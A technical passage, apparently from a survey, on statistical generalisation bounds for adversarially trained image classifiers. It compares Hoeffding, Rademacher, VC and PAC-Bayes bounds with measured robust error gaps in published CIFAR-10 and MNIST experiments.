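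The Hoeffding margin on the 50,000 training pictures would be 0.0055 for a classifier fixed in advance. The measured gap of 0.49 is about 90 times larger, so any bound that holds for this network must add at least about 0.49 to its training error.

Xiao and colleagues report that later methods reduced the gap to about 20 points, with roughly 80% accuracy on attacked training pictures and 60% on attacked test pictures. Of the 29-point reduction, 13 points came from better test accuracy and 16 from worse training accuracy.

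Recent test results are in a similar range. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists accuracies of 27–64% for robust CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, when each colour value may change by up to 8/255 of its range. The same models are 82–94% accurate on unaltered pictures.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports much smaller gaps. For a wide ResNet trained without data augmentation, its method lowers what it calls the robust generalisation gap from 6.30% to 3.03% and raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.48% to 56.20%. On 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.4 points for the difference between two fixed classifiers, so it cannot confirm the 1.7-point improvement in accuracy. A test that used the number of images on which the two networks disagree might confirm it.

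Gaps from different studies are hard to compare, partly because they depend on when training stops. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks during training and then declines, while the error on attacked training pictures keeps falling. The decline is worse for attacks of size 8/255 than 2/255. A uniform bound has to cover the final network as well as the best one, so stopping early reduces the measured gap but not the bound's margin.

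An experiment with shuffled labels suggests why Rademacher bounds are so large for these networks. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shuffled the labels of the training images it had classed as unlearnable. A ResNet still reached nearly 100% accuracy on these images under attack, and its test accuracy followed the same course as with the correct labels.

Suppose these pictures make up a fraction p of the sample and the network could fit any labelling of them in this way. As with the earlier classes that could produce any pattern of errors, the Rademacher complexity of its worst-case losses would then be at least about p/2, and the bound would add at least p to the training error.

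### What an attack can measure

PGD searches over pixel changes and may miss the worst one, so the error it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case error for the same pictures.

Suppose a fixed attack fools a fixed classifier on 30% of 10,000 held-out pictures. With δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding margin is 0.012, so the risk under that attack is at most 31.2% with 95% confidence. A stronger attack might fool the classifier on 60% of the same pictures, and the bound would still be correct for the original attack. More test pictures would narrow the margin but would not account for errors the original attack failed to find.

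The gap between training and test error is even harder to interpret, because PGD may underestimate both errors. If it underestimates worst-case error by 10 points on the training images and by 2 on the test images, the true gap is 8 points smaller than the measured one. If it underestimates the error more on the test images, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

The certified error is an upper bound on the worst-case error. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given input can fool the classifier, and the tester counts every input without one as an error, even though some of these inputs may be safe. The semidefinite surrogate that Yin and colleagues use works this way.

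Using an attack and certificates together gives a range for the true worst-case risk. Suppose that the attack fools the classifier on 30% of the 10,000 pictures and that certificates cover 55%, which leaves a certified error of 45%. If each of the two bounds may fail with probability 0.025, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, and the true worst-case risk is between 28.6% and 46.4% with 95% confidence. Sampling accounts for less than 3 of the nearly 18 percentage points in this range. Only a stronger attack or a better certificate can reduce the rest.

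### Trends in the MNIST experiments

Yin and colleagues tested whether the gap changes as their theorems suggest. They drew only 1,000 MNIST training pictures at random, to make the gap easier to see, and trained a linear classifier for all ten digits on the worst permitted version of each picture. For linear classifiers, an exact formula gives this worst version. They added a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the average loss, and ran ten trials for each combination of λ and attack size ε.

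The gap shrank as λ grew, as the theory suggests. The same trend appeared in a four-layer network trained on the full MNIST training set, with PGD in place of the exact formula. However, a smaller gap does not mean a better classifier. A large enough λ would set every weight to zero. The classifier would then ignore its input, so it would have almost no gap but be wrong about 90% of the time.

In another experiment, they set λ to 0 and varied the number of pixels. They made smaller pictures of 196 pixels by merging each 2-by-2 patch into one pixel, and larger ones of 3,136 pixels by replacing each pixel of value a with four of value a/2. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of each picture. The gap grew with the number of pixels.

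Enlarging the pictures is equivalent to making the attack stronger. Each of the four new pixels has only half the original value, but an attack of size ε can still change each one by ε. If a linear classifier spreads its weight evenly over the four, the attack changes its score exactly as much as an attack of size 2ε on the original picture would, and no other division of the weight reduces this effect. The result is consistent with the theorem, whose attack term is proportional to ε√d, but it is not independent evidence that dimension matters when the relative strength of the attack stays the same.

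Yin and colleagues plotted the gaps but did not compute the bounds. With ε = 0.1, weight vectors of length at most 1, a margin parameter γ of 1 and 1,000 pictures, the attack term in their bound for ten classes is 2.8 for 196 pixels, 5.6 for 784 and 11.2 for 3,136. The gap in error rates can never exceed 1, so all three values are vacuous and the measured gap cannot keep doubling with them. Even with all 60,000 MNIST training pictures, the attack term for 784 pixels would be 0.72. The experiments therefore support the direction of the predicted changes but not their size.

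### Bounds below 1 for majority votes

Viallard and colleagues computed their bounds for weighted votes of decision trees on pairs of similar classes, such as the digits 1 and 7. They used about 7,000 pictures to train the trees and choose the initial weights P, and another 5,000 to choose the final weights Q and compute the bound. This left about 2,000 pictures for testing. The attacks could move a picture by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.

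For each picture, they attacked the vote weighted by P, then made 100 versions of the resulting perturbation by adding a little random noise. They used both PGD and IFGSM, a simpler attack that repeatedly moves the input according to the sign of the gradient. The table gives their results for trees that output only +1 or −1. The plain attacks target the final vote and add no noise.

| Training | Attack | Test error under the plain attack | Averaged test risk | Bound on the averaged risk |
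|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | PGD | 0.245 | 0.263 | 0.577 |
| No defence | IFGSM | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.170 |
| Against sampled PGD | PGD | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.065 |

The bounds in the table cover one randomly sampled perturbation of each picture, not an attacker who searches for the worst one. In the IFGSM figures, the bound for votes trained without a defence was 0.170, but plain PGD caused an error of 0.245 within the same distance limit.

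Even PGD seems to have missed some errors. Without a defence, the sampled perturbations caused more errors than plain PGD, although they were made for a different vote. Both figures come from the same images, so sampling noise in the test set cannot explain the difference. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the added noise can make the sampled perturbations about 1% longer than the limit.

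Viallard and colleagues argue that their bounds also give guarantees for the usual worst-case risk, because the errors measured under plain attacks stayed below the corresponding bounds. But those errors are only lower bounds on the worst-case error, which could still exceed the computed bounds. The paper also proves that the worst-case risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the worst perturbed examples and the sampled ones. If sampling never produces the worst version of any picture, that distance is 1, and the result doesn't limit the worst-case risk at all.

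The held-out test is again tighter for the averaged risk. With 2,000 pictures, the Hoeffding margin is 0.027, so the upper limits are 0.048 with the defence and 0.290 without it. The corresponding computed bounds are 0.065 and 0.577. Part of the difference comes from bounding the vote's error by twice the average error of its members. If members with 40% of the voting weight are wrong on every picture and the rest are right, the vote is always right, but this step gives a bound of 0.8 before any margin is added.

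The averaged-max risk, which counts an error if any of the 100 perturbations fools the vote, has weaker bounds. With sampled PGD in both training and testing, the easily computed version of the bound was 0.143, for a test risk of 0.025. When the trees could output any value between −1 and 1, the test risk was similar, at 0.028, but the bound rose to 1.389. Without a defence, the bound was 1.667. The increase came from the penalty for disagreement among the trees about which perturbation is worst. When trees output only +1 or −1, many perturbations are often equally bad for a tree, which makes agreement easier.

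### Simulations with a known risk

With real data the true risk is unknown, so experiments cannot directly check how often a bound holds. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* instead uses simulated data, with a linear classifier on two features and no adversary. It estimates each trained classifier's true risk from 10,000 new examples. The true risk was about 0.229 with 50 training examples and 0.220 with 5,000.

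Adding the fixed-classifier Hoeffding margin to the training error gave an average bound of 0.381 with 50 examples and 0.239 with 5,000. The simulation capped the VC bound at 1.000 for samples of up to 200 examples, and the bound was 0.441 with 5,000. A PAC-Bayes bound was between the two, at 0.600 with 50 examples and 0.264 with 5,000.

Although the classifier was tested on its own training data, the Hoeffding formula's coverage was close to or above the intended 95%, because such a simple classifier hardly overfits. With 50 examples the margin is 0.173, so the average training error must have been about 0.208, only 0.02 below the true risk. That gap is much smaller than the margin, whereas the gap for the adversarially trained ResNet was 90 times the margin. The coverage estimates are rough because they come from 30 runs per setting, and even 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with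 a true coverage of about 90%.

When errors are rare, an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance, can be much tighter than Hoeffding's. In an easier version of the problem, with 200 examples and a true risk of about 0.0003, the Hoeffding bound averaged 0.087 and the empirical Bernstein bound averaged 0.010. The VC bound was 0.907.

These results concern ordinary risk, but the VC margin would be the same for worst-case risk under a norm-bounded attack, because such attacks do not change the VC dimension of linear classifiers. With 5,000 examples and two features, the margin would be about 0.23.

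### Bounds computed for trained networks

Before anyone computed such bounds for attacked networks, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) found that the best Rademacher bounds of the time were vacuous for the ordinary error of trained ReLU networks. On MNIST, VC bounds were vacuous even with only 72 hidden units in the first layer. The paper obtained PAC-Bayes bounds below 1 for networks with millions of parameters, but the weights of these networks are sampled at random for each prediction.

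Xiao and colleagues' norm-based bounds for worst-case risk exceed 10⁹ for VGG networks. The bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so getting them below 1 would take more than 10¹⁸ times as much data, if the weight norms and scores stayed the same.

They also used the bounds to explain differences between measured gaps, which requires only that the bounds and gaps rise and fall together. The attacks used PGD with changes of up to 8/255. Their 19-layer VGG network (VGG-19) had the following errors.

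| Training | Test condition | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered pictures | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Ordinary | Under attack | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Unaltered pictures | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | Under attack | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

The network with a gap of 0% misclassifies every attacked picture, so a small gap does not indicate robustness unless the training error is also low.

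On unaltered pictures, adversarial training raised the gap from 10.45% to 26.34%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to weights that are larger relative to the scores. Across 88 trained models, adversarial training consistently produced larger weight norms than ordinary training. Stronger weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, reduced the norms and improved generalisation, but the networks fit the training data less well. With weight decay set to 10⁻², training failed completely.

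Xiao and colleagues' explanation is weaker for the rise in the measured gap from 26.34% to 58.90%. Both figures come from the same network, so the rise cannot come from its weights. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the other factors in the bounds, but they compare their own bound under attack with a clean bound that was derived by a different method and has no factor for layer width. Most of the predicted increase comes from the width factor. Setting ε to 0 in their own bound, with pixel values between 0 and 1, lowers it by only about 3%, whereas the measured gap more than halves without the attack.

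The bounds below 1 for attacked networks come from PAC-Bayes methods, not Rademacher complexity. In *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues note that PAC-Bayes bounds often become vacuous under attack because the error on the sample rises. They avoid this with smoothed models, which add random noise to the input and average the predictions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) extends certificates for individual inputs to guarantees for unseen data.

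Smoothing makes certification possible because a small change to the input barely changes the distribution of its noisy versions. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in each coordinate, and the network predicts the correct class on a share q > 1/2 of the noisy versions. No attack of Euclidean size below sΦ⁻¹(q) can change the majority prediction, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For s = 0.25 and q = 0.9, this radius is 0.32. The certificate covers every attack within the radius, including those PGD would miss, but it applies to the smoothed model, not the original network.

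*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on the risk under attack without held-out data. It uses a statistic of the training set called the adversarial complexity. The training error under attack would not be enough alone, because the predictor may have overfitted. The lower bound is useful because it can show that a high upper bound reflects a high risk and not just a loose proof.
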